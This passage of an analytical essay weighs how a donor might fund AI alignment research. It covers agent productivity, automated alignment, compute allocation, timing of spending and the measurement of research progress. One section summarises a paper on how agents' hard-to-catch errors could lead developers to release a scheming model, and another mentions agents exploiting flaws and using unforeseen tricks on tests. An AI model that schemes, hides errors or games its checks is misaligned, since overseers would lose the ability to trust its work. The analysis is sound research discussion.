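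These figures cover AI research in general, not alignment specifically, and only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The mix of those tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement.

The median researcher also used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A donor who paid that on top of $250,000 per person-year could support 12 researchers with $10 million, instead of 40. Each would have to be 3.4 times as productive to justify the added cost.

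The saving on a task depends heavily on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a three-hour task costs $375 in human time. An agent attempts it for $20, a researcher spends half an hour checking the result, and if the agent has failed, the researcher does the whole task. At a 23% success rate the average cost is $371, so the agent saves almost nothing. At 46% the average cost falls to $285. But if checking takes two hours, the average cost at 46% is $473, which is more than the $375 it costs for the researcher to work alone.

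### Convincing but wrong

The main objection to automated alignment research is about checking. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could lead people to release a dangerous AI system even if the agents never try to sabotage anything. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new generation is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is favourable, developers release the new generation, which then helps to assess its own successor.

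Such an assessment depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests and have to judge how strong that evidence is. These tasks differ from checking a proof, where experts agree on what counts as correct, and from spotting a bus in a photograph, which people do reliably even though they can't define exactly how.

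Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every test as easily as an honest one. The chance is then about 9%, even though nobody has made a mistake in any single result.

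Human researchers make errors of judgement too. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity ended the idea. Physicists could afford to be wrong for decades. An alignment team that is wrong about a powerful system may find out only after its release. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors would be harder to catch than human ones:

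- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers do not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
- Copies of one model share the same training and the same blind spots, so their results are more closely correlated than those of separate human teams.
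- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between results become harder to trace.
- A solution for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

Researchers can't fix this just by rating the agents' work, because the ratings would contain the same misjudgements. The paper considers two main remedies. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing new tests. But nobody can confirm that it has without a way to judge the harder task, or a theory good enough to predict what the agents will do.

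The other remedy, scalable oversight, breaks a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue until a human judge has to settle only one crucial point. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgements. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated, as with the ten papers.

The argument describes how automated research could fail but doesn't estimate how often it would. Anthropic's experiments support part of it, since nobody foresaw the agents' tricks. But the researchers discovered those tricks because the problems had known answers. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarked faults partly for this reason, and accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to judge. The argument is therefore weakest for the kind of work agents have already done well, and strongest for the final decision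 about whether a system is safe.

Such judgements limit how much agents can add, even if the agents are excellent at everything else. If judgement takes up 40% of a researcher's time and agents do the rest instantly and for free, output rises to only 2.5 times its previous level.

### The value of human research today

The marginal return before a deadline is inversely proportional to the total work done by then, so abundant AI labour could make human research far less valuable. In the log-uniform example with the rocketry limit, after 10,000 person-years of work, the next 1,000 add about 1.6 percentage points to the chance of success if no other work follows. If agents do the equivalent of a million person-years before the deadline, the same 1,000 human person-years add:

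ln(1,011,000/1,010,000) / ln(350) = 0.017 percentage points

That is about a hundredth as much. If an agent-hour were worth a human hour, a million person-years would currently cost about $44 billion at $22 an hour, or 24 times the philanthropic total for 2026. But the price may fall a long way before the deadline, and AI companies can spend far more than philanthropists.

The calculation assumes that human and AI research simply add together. Human work might instead make the later AI work better, for example by giving agents sounder tests to aim at. Let H be the amount of human work, A the amount of AI work, and q the usefulness of an AI person-year compared with a human one. Total effort is then:

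Z = H + qA

Another 1,000 human person-years raise H directly and may also raise q, and a small rise in q affects the whole million. The results below assume q starts at 1.

| Rise in q from the human work | Gain in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.017 points |
| 1% | 0.18 points |
| 5% | 0.84 points |
| 10% | 1.6 points |

At 10% the human work is worth as much as it was without any AI labour, and above 10% it is worth more. This follows from a simple pattern. If 1% more human work raises q by η%, and agents do nearly all the research, then:

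Marginal chance per human person-year ≈ η / (H ln(y/z))

The amount of human work done before the agents take over matters here, not the amount of AI work, and the human total is still small. The human work also has to come early, because better tests can't help agents that have already finished.

Much the same is true if q is the probability that the AI work is sound. Suppose humans will do 25,000 person-years of research by the deadline, which gives a 16% chance of success by itself. A million person-years of sound AI work would raise that to 79%, while unsound work would add nothing. Each percentage point added to q then raises the chance of success by 0.63 percentage points. The benefit is even larger if unsound work would also persuade people to release a dangerous system.

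Not all human research raises q. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so paying people to suggest training methods may soon achieve little. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving to designing tests that agents can improve against without exploiting flaws. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring oversight methods on problems that are easy for specialists to judge but hard for other people, or on finished research that a model has not seen. They also propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a set of papers and a second team try to find them. Work like this looks like a better use of the donor's money than research that agents will soon do more cheaply.

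Agents also speed up AI development, which brings the deadline closer. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and judged that help from AI probably explains most of the increase. If the deadline depends only on AI progress and that pace continues, five years of progress will take about 2.6 years. Human researchers would then reach about 16,000 person-years by the deadline instead of 25,000. Agents would have to contribute 9,000 useful person-years of alignment research to make up the loss. That would be easy if they contributed a million, but not if most of their work is too hard to check.

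### A laboratory that divides its computing power

AI companies face the same question of timing when they decide how to use their chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting the loss of service to customers and the delay to AI progress.

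| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts | 18 months at full speed |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case |
| Computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers |
| Growth in computing power | doubles every six months |
| Service that customers may lose | 11.5% of what they would get in the 18 months |

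Monthly risk rises with the AI's capability. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later risk by e<sup>−S</sup>. Returns to safety computing diminish quickly. Half of the usual learning happens without any dedicated computing power, and the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

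When customers give up computing power for safety research, and safety gets more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case. Also slowing capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point at this budget.

Early spending helps more because safety knowledge reduces only future risk. In the 75% case, knowledge that halves all later risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 50% if it arrived at the start. If it arrived when AI was halfway to its final capability, the chance would be 58%, because a quarter of the risk would already have passed, and if it arrived at the end, it would make no difference. Customers also lose less from an early cut in their share of computing power, because computing power is scarcer then and the models are weaker, so each percentage point provides less service. In Gan's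 main case, the ratio of safety computing to customer computing should fall by at least 10% a month.

That conclusion assumes that the danger ends when the 18 months do, that lost service counts equally at every date, and that safety learning depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount. If better AI made safety research more productive, the case for waiting would be stronger, but later spending could be better only if productivity more than tripled over the 18 months.

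Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built from risk judgements, not as estimates of real probabilities. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works, which is what the donor's advisers disagree about.

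### Spending now or saving

A donor can adapt this reasoning to money. Under the deadline formula, a person-year of ordinary research is worth the same whenever it happens, as long as it happens in time. Waiting a year then multiplies the value of a dollar by:

(1 + investment return) × chance that the deadline is still ahead × useful work per dollar next year / useful work per dollar now

If investments return 7% and there is a 10% chance that the deadline passes during the year, the first two factors multiply to 0.96. Because this is close to 1, the choice depends mainly on what the money will buy. The changes in price and usefulness in the table are invented.

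| Use of the money | Value of waiting a year, if spending now is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| Human research, with pay rising 10% a year | 0.88 |
| Human work that prepares for AI research, with the same rise in pay and a fifth less useful after a year's delay | 0.70 |
| AI research, with its price halving each year | 1.93 |

Someone who expects agents to become much cheaper and better therefore has good reason to save money for them, and to pay now for the people, tests and organisations that will make the agents' work trustworthy. The argument for saving is weaker for a small donor than the table suggests, because larger funders can buy the same agents and may soon have more money than the field can absorb. The agents' research will also be worth little if too few people can check it.

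Early grants can also create organisations for later funders to support. The donor's $10 million would run four organisations of ten people for a year. If only two succeed, they may go on to spend much larger sums from funders who prefer established groups. A donor who waits until the large funders arrive gives up most of this advantage.

Donors whose wealth is in AI company shares have a harder choice, because the value of those shares depends on how fast AI develops. Suppose fast and slow development are equally likely. If development is fast, their shares triple, but many other donors also become richer and little time remains, so a dollar achieves only 30% of what it achieves today. If it is slow, their shares halve and a dollar achieves as much as it does now. Holding a dollar of shares therefore achieves 0.5 × 3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.70 times as much as giving it now, so giving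 now is better. A donor who instead multiplied the average growth of the shares by the average usefulness of money would get 1.14 and wrongly hold the shares.

The answer changes if a dollar in the fast future achieves more than half of what it does today, which could happen if agents are cheap and people know how to check the agents' work. The shares would then provide the most money in the future where AI is most urgent. Selling some of them protects a donor against the slow future but leaves less money for the fast one. Selling also reduces the donor's financial reason to avoid grants that might hurt the company, such as support for independent evaluators.

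Some of these donors cannot sell their shares yet, because employees often have to wait months after a company goes public. They may be able to borrow against the shares, or agree with another donor who will fund alignment now in return for their support of that donor's preferred cause later.

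## Measuring whether alignment research is productive

The comparisons so far rely on assumed figures for how much a dollar of research achieves. To replace them with evidence, a donor would need to measure the productivity of alignment research, meaning how much each unit of effort reduces risk. Nobody can observe that reduction directly, so funders rely on measurable proxies for alignment progress.

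### What a measure would have to do

A good proxy has to track the effect of research, which differs from the change in risk. Suppose that over one year, advances in AI would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 25% without new alignment research, but only to 22% with it. The research has made the risk 3 percentage points lower than it would have been, even though the risk rose by 2 points over the year.

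The proxy also has to predict which projects will have the largest effect. Suppose a donor is choosing among ten projects whose true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a perfect measure, the donor would pick the best project, which on average is 1.54σ better than one picked at random. If the proxy has a correlation of r with true value, choosing the project with the highest score gains r × 1.54σ on average. With a correlation of 0.5 the gain is 0.77σ, and with a negative correlation the donor would do better choosing at random.

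Finally, the proxy has to be available before the money is spent. If a funder spends $100 million evenly over the five years before a deadline, waiting three years for a result leaves $40 million to redirect, while waiting six months leaves $90 million. A six-month proxy with a correlation of 0.4 is then slightly more useful than a three-year proxy with a correlation of 0.8, because 0.4 × 90 is more than 0.8 × 40.

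### Counting people

The simplest proxies measure effort. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates a headcount of about 1,100 in September 2025, with the number of technical staff growing by 21% a year. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an intuitive guess.

Readers disputed both the past and the present figures. The growth model assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. One reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, and the author agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high. Another noticed that the new version had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50–100%.

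The largest gap concerns AI companies. The tally lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in total. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's Bloomberg column counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce. About 200 of them were at OpenAI. Replacing 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from about 600 to 890. However, Mentat points out that the column doesn't clearly define safety work, so its count may include people who do no alignment research.

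A donor needs these counts to judge neglectedness and to calculate progress per person. They don't measure progress itself, because a field that hired 100 people who achieved nothing would still have grown by 100.

### Counting papers and citations

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO's latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with American authors. These are 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about 10% of all AI research. That implies about 2 million AI articles overall, which would put safety's share close to 3%.

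The 600 technical staff in the headcount can't have written most of these articles, because producing all of the roughly 9,400 published each year would take about 16 per person. ETO deliberately uses a very broad definition of safety, and the machine-learning model that sorts the articles sometimes includes irrelevant ones. As ETO notes, researchers have no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field.

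A narrower count covers the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using titles and abstracts, an AI model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026 as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026, which is still to come. The safety papers include 657 on interpretability, which studies models' internal workings, but only nine on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, and five on model organisms. A donor who funded research according to the number of conference papers it produced would therefore heavily favour interpretability, whatever its effect on risk. The count also misses much alignment work that appears only in reports and blog posts.

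Counting company research has similar problems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify, from their titles alone, 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The three lists cover different years and kinds of publication, and a title reveals little about whether the work reduced any risk.

Citations are some evidence of quality. In the data for 2018 to 2023, ETO found an average of 28 citations for a safety article and 16 for an AI article in general. But citations measure attention from other researchers, and people with no interest in alignment may often cite a technique that also improves products. Citations also take years to accumulate, which puts recent work at a disadvantage. The number of safety articles with Indian authors grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, and these articles average 13 citations. The number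 with American authors grew by 66%, and these average 48. Some of the gap in citations may be because the articles with Indian authors are newer.

Neither count shows whether a result is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed limitations, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One person coded the papers, and because there were only ten, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%.

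### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Benchmarks are standard tests that score AI models. They are fast and cheap, and they measure models' behaviour instead of researchers' activity. However, a safety score can rise simply because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens.

They first gave dozens of models ordinary capability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of test results that varied most between models. For chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in test results. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that more capable models always score as safer, and −1 means that they always score as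 less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts; used to test oversight methods | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
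| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, several safety benchmarks were effectively capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they studied could allow "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They list grant applications as one cause, because researchers can attract funders by describing ordinary capability work as safety work.

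A high correlation suggests that the property will improve as companies build better models, so extra research on it is more likely to be unnecessary, even if the property is important. In the terms used for the donor's advisers, that part of the problem is closer to "solved anyway". A negative correlation suggests that the problem will get worse unless someone works on it. But a low correlation alone doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

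These correlations also compare different models, whereas a researcher may want to know whether a method improves one particular model. The distinction matters for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Among language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a more direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

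The reason is that, for a simple right-or-wrong question, the Brier score adds two terms:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The overconfident model therefore ranks first because it is more accurate. If the same model is measured twice and its accuracy does not change, any improvement in its Brier score comes from better calibration.

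### Later tests of the benchmarks

Newer studies test whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. This may be because some of the benchmarks are invalid, or because a word such as "bias" covers several separate properties.

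Scores on BBQ-accuracy, a widely used bias test, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. Ren and colleagues had found a similar problem with the version of BBQ in which the context makes the answer clear. BBQ's creators intended that version only as a comparison, but developers reported its scores as a safety result.

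Tests of AI agents disagree too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks that developers might use to choose a safe agent. One of them, R-Judge, has a model read records of agents' actions and label each as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets:

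F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the safest AgentHarm result of 18 models. On R-Judge, however, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless, the worst result in the group. The AgentHarm score does not separate refusal from failure, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to finish a harmful task.

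Small samples can also mislead funders. When Wang and colleagues compared seven models, safety on AgentHarm seemed to trade off against recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was 0.02 when they compared 18 models. A funder who had acted on the first result would have tried to fix a trade-off that probably didn't exist.

Some safety tests are informative. AgentHarm results agreed fairly well with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, even after adjusting for models' general knowledge. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that capability and safety seem only partly correlated in agents, and that safety training reduced their vulnerabilities by more than greater capability alone would predict. The donor can therefore use a benchmark as evidence about the behaviour it tests, but not as a measure of overall alignment progress.

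*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a more capable model can be more dangerous because it can do harmful things that a weaker one can't. A model might therefore improve on every test of honesty and politeness while posing more total risk.

### Adoption by developers

Another proxy is whether AI companies use a technique in the models they release. This is a harder test than publication, because the technique has to work at full scale and be worth its cost. For example, the weak-to-strong method that scored well in Anthropic's automated experiments made no clear difference in the company's production training system.

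Measuring research by its adoption favours methods that help to sell products. Companies widely use RLHF, for example, but people still dispute its net effect on risk. A method for detecting a scheming superintelligence might have no users today because no current model needs it. Other valuable research, such as a demonstration that a popular safety method fails, never becomes a technique.

The donor also has to ask what would have happened without the funding. Suppose a $2 million project produces a method that five companies adopt, but one of them would have developed the same method six months later. The project then brought the benefit forward by six months. Counting the five adoptions as five successes would greatly overstate its effect, unless those six months came just before the deadline.

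Companies often keep their training methods secret, so outsiders may not know which ones they have adopted. Funders could ask a company to tell them privately which methods it uses, what it used before, and how much worse the model is without each current method. The last is the most informative, because a company may keep using a technique that no longer has any effect.

### Expert judgement

Experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers, such as whether a new theory addresses the right question, but it is hard to get precise answers from them. Dearnaley, for example, guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. If the work to date took 10,000 person-years and progress is proportional to effort, the next 1,000 person-years would add only 1 to 2 percentage points. The guess has a range of 10 points, so repeating it every year would reveal almost nothing about each year's productivity.

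A survey can also fail to separate research progress from news about how hard the problem is. Research may have caused part of the fall in Dalrymple's estimate of extinction risk, but Dalrymple may also have learned that the problem was easier than it had seemed. Only the part caused by research would show that past spending was productive. A better survey would ask experts to compare the present with a world in which a particular project had never happened.

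A few years after making a grant, funders can ask reviewers whether the research was productive. By then the reviewers can see what the project produced and whether anyone built on it. But they still have to imagine what the researchers would have done without the money, and grantmakers who review their own decisions have a reason to remember them favorably. Reviews work better if the grantmaker records a prediction when approving the grant and someone else scores it later.

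Many funders also compare proposals with a cost-effectiveness threshold, which is the lowest return they will accept. If a percentage point of success is worth $10 billion, as before, and the donor requires $3 of value per dollar, a $10 million grant must raise the chance of success by 0.003 percentage points. No later review could detect a change that small. The threshold helps keep decisions consistent, but passing it shows only that someone forecast a high enough return.

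### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, published models that combine several of these judgements into one number. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how models resist inputs designed to cause errors.

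For each participant, the formula is:

QARYs = role × ability × career total of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

"Role" converts other jobs into an equivalent number of scientists. A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, who would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years instead of on something irrelevant to safety. With every other factor set to 1, the programme produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 for each $1 million.

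The full model also covers paying one talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans, hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. The model sets the scientist's ability and the topic's relevance at 10 each, so the year is worth about 100 QARYs before other adjustments and 84 after them. The table shows how the results change if the scientist and a PhD student, whose ability is also set at 10, have average ability instead.

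| Programme | QARYs per $1m, published | QARYs per $1m, average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | 340 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | 170 | 17 |
| University student group | 140 | 140 |
| One PhD student for five years | 35 | 3.5 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 19 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The scientist falls from second place to fourth, just below the summer course, and the PhD student falls from fourth to last. In the discussion of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one reader asked where the tenfold ability came from, because every ability setting in the published files seemed to be 1. The reader could notice this because the code was public.

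Assumptions about time matter even more for long-term programmes. The model discounts the value of research by 20% a year, so one year of work now is worth six years of work done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year of work now would be worth 0.23 years of work done then. The student group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

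Relevance is equally uncertain. Companion models for professionals put a $5,200 conference social at 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 170 times the figure for the funded scientist. This figure assumes that the event slightly changed what many researchers worked on for years afterwards. That assumption was based on organisers' beliefs, and nobody had compared attendees' research before and after the event.

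The Center for AI Safety presents the models as a starting point for discussion. They are useful in that role because they show which assumptions drive a disagreement, and a funder can then collect evidence on the most important ones. But a QARY still measures effort, so a year of excellent work on a relevant topic counts in full even if the researcher discovers nothing.

### What economists can measure

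Economists have a standard way to measure the productivity of research. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), define it as:

Research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. Its best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. For the American economy as a whole, the paper finds that research productivity has fallen by more than 5% a year since the 1930s.

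In alignment, the denominator of this fraction is uncertain but can be estimated. The numerator is missing because alignment has no agreed unit of progress, and each new generation of AI can change what researchers need to achieve.

Estimates of alignment research productivity depend heavily on how output is measured. At 21% growth a year, the number of technical safety staff rose about 3.8-fold between 2019 and 2026. Over the same period, safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences rose from 9 to 999, so papers per person rose about 29-fold. If only papers with a known link to a safety organisation or funder count, the number rose from 5 to at least 150, or about 8-fold per person. If output means methods that experts agree will align superintelligence, it was zero in both years. The donor cannot tell from these figures whether the productivity of alignment research is rising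 or falling.

### When funding follows the proxy

A proxy that tracked progress well in the past can stop doing so once funding depends on it. Suppose each person-year of alignment work raises a benchmark score by 1 point and produces 2 units of true progress. Suppose also that a person-year spent making models more capable raises the score by 3 points but produces −0.5 units, because it brings the deadline closer.

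At first, every research group divides its time equally between the two activities. Groups with 10, 20 and 40 person-years then raise the score by 20, 40 and 80 points and produce 7.5, 15 and 30 units of progress. Score gains correlate perfectly with progress, so the benchmark looks like an ideal basis for allocating funding.

The donor now offers the largest group $10 million for another 40 person-years and promises to renew the grant if the score rises enough. The group responds by moving most of its staff to capability work.

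| | Before the promise | After the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years on alignment | 20 | 5 |
| Person-years on capability | 20 | 35 |
| Rise in benchmark score | 80 | 110 |
| True progress | 30 | −7.5 |

The score rises by 38% more than before, but the research now does more harm than good. The earlier correlation existed because larger groups did more of both kinds of work, so it couldn't be used to predict what would happen if a group changed the balance between them. This can happen without anyone cheating, since the staff may sincerely believe that a higher score means a safer model.

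The most direct remedy is to test every method on the same underlying model. Capability work then can't raise the score by producing a stronger model, and alignment work becomes the better way to get a grant renewed. But Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often abandoned such rules once a benchmark became popular. They prefer measures that remove the effect of capability by design, such as the direct measure of calibration error. However, a model can get a perfect result on that measure by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. Funders should therefore check whether simple strategies like this, or answering "unsafe" every time, score well on a test before they tie funding to it.

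A second remedy is to have independent experts examine some of the work in depth. In the example, suppose the donor adds w points to the score for each unit of true progress that the experts find. A person-year of alignment work then earns 1 + 2w points, compared with 3 − 0.5w for capability work, so alignment work scores higher if w is more than 0.8. If the experts examine only one grant in five, chosen at random, w has to be more than 4. This can correct the incentive even if the experts make occasional mistakes, but not if they share the researchers' blind spots. Undetected errors in automated research could make the problem of shared blind spots worse.

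Independent replication is expensive but can be worthwhile. In the example, if the donor spends $1 million of the $10 million on checking, 36 person-years remain. If the checks keep the group's time equally divided, the group produces 27 units of progress, compared with −7.5 without checks. Navaie proposes that funders, journals and laboratories score safety claims on practices such as independent verification, with safeguards against gaming the scores. Such scores can show whether strong evidence supports a claim, but not how much the result reduces risk.

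Funders can also keep some tests secret until a grant ends and change them between rounds. They can set aside a fixed part of the budget for theory and other work that has no usable test, and rely on expert reviewers to judge it. Otherwise, funding will gradually shift to the research that is easiest to score and away from research that may matter more.

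## How much society should spend in total

A donor with $10 million has to take the size of the field as given, but a government could change it. How much the government should spend also depends on the problem's unknown tractability, because even an enormous threat doesn't justify spending that makes no difference. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) combines the threat and the tractability in one calculation.

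Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He then applies the $10 million value of a life that US agencies use to set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). If the danger lies within the next 20 years, eliminating it would be worth about 5% of GDP a year. His calculation leaves out future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes.

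Jones has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), the Chinese translation of a later article. The model dates from March 2025.

### Jones's model

Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk of extinction as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e<sup>−αNx</sup>

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove. N is the number of people, x is the share of income each person spends, and α is the effectiveness of their spending. Jones sets α using a more intuitive number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate. If the danger comes after T years, αN equals −T ln(1 − ξ). In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years.

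People should keep spending until the last dollar they give up is worth as much to them as the safety it buys. Let L be the value of a person's remaining life, which is about 122 times a year's consumption after Jones allows for ageing and discounting over the ten years. Jones also assumes that money becomes more valuable to people as they have less of it, in proportion to one over the square of consumption. The best x then satisfies:

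αNφδ₀L × e<sup>−αNx</sup> = 1 / (1 − x)²

The left side is the benefit of another dollar and the right side is the sacrifice. When x is zero, the exponential and the right side both equal 1, so society should spend nothing if:

αNφδ₀L ≤ 1

In the baseline this product is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, or about 4.2, so the first dollar brings about $4.20 of benefit. As spending rises, each additional dollar brings less benefit and requires a greater sacrifice, until the two are equal at 15.8% of GDP a year. With the other values unchanged, the best amount would be zero if φ were below about 12%, if ξ were below about 15%, or if δ₀ were below about 0.24%.

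| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Share of removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 | 44% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 33% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 76% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 15% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 87% |
| Danger after 5 years | 16.9 | 44% |
| Danger after 20 years | 10.2 | 76% |
| Counting one future generation | 29.5 | 87% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including a risk between 0 and 2%, φ between 0 and 1, and ξ between 0 and 0.99. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of simulations where the best amount was zero fell to 12.8%.

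In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the $1.85 billion total of Manifund's figures for 2026.

### One year's cost, ten years' benefit

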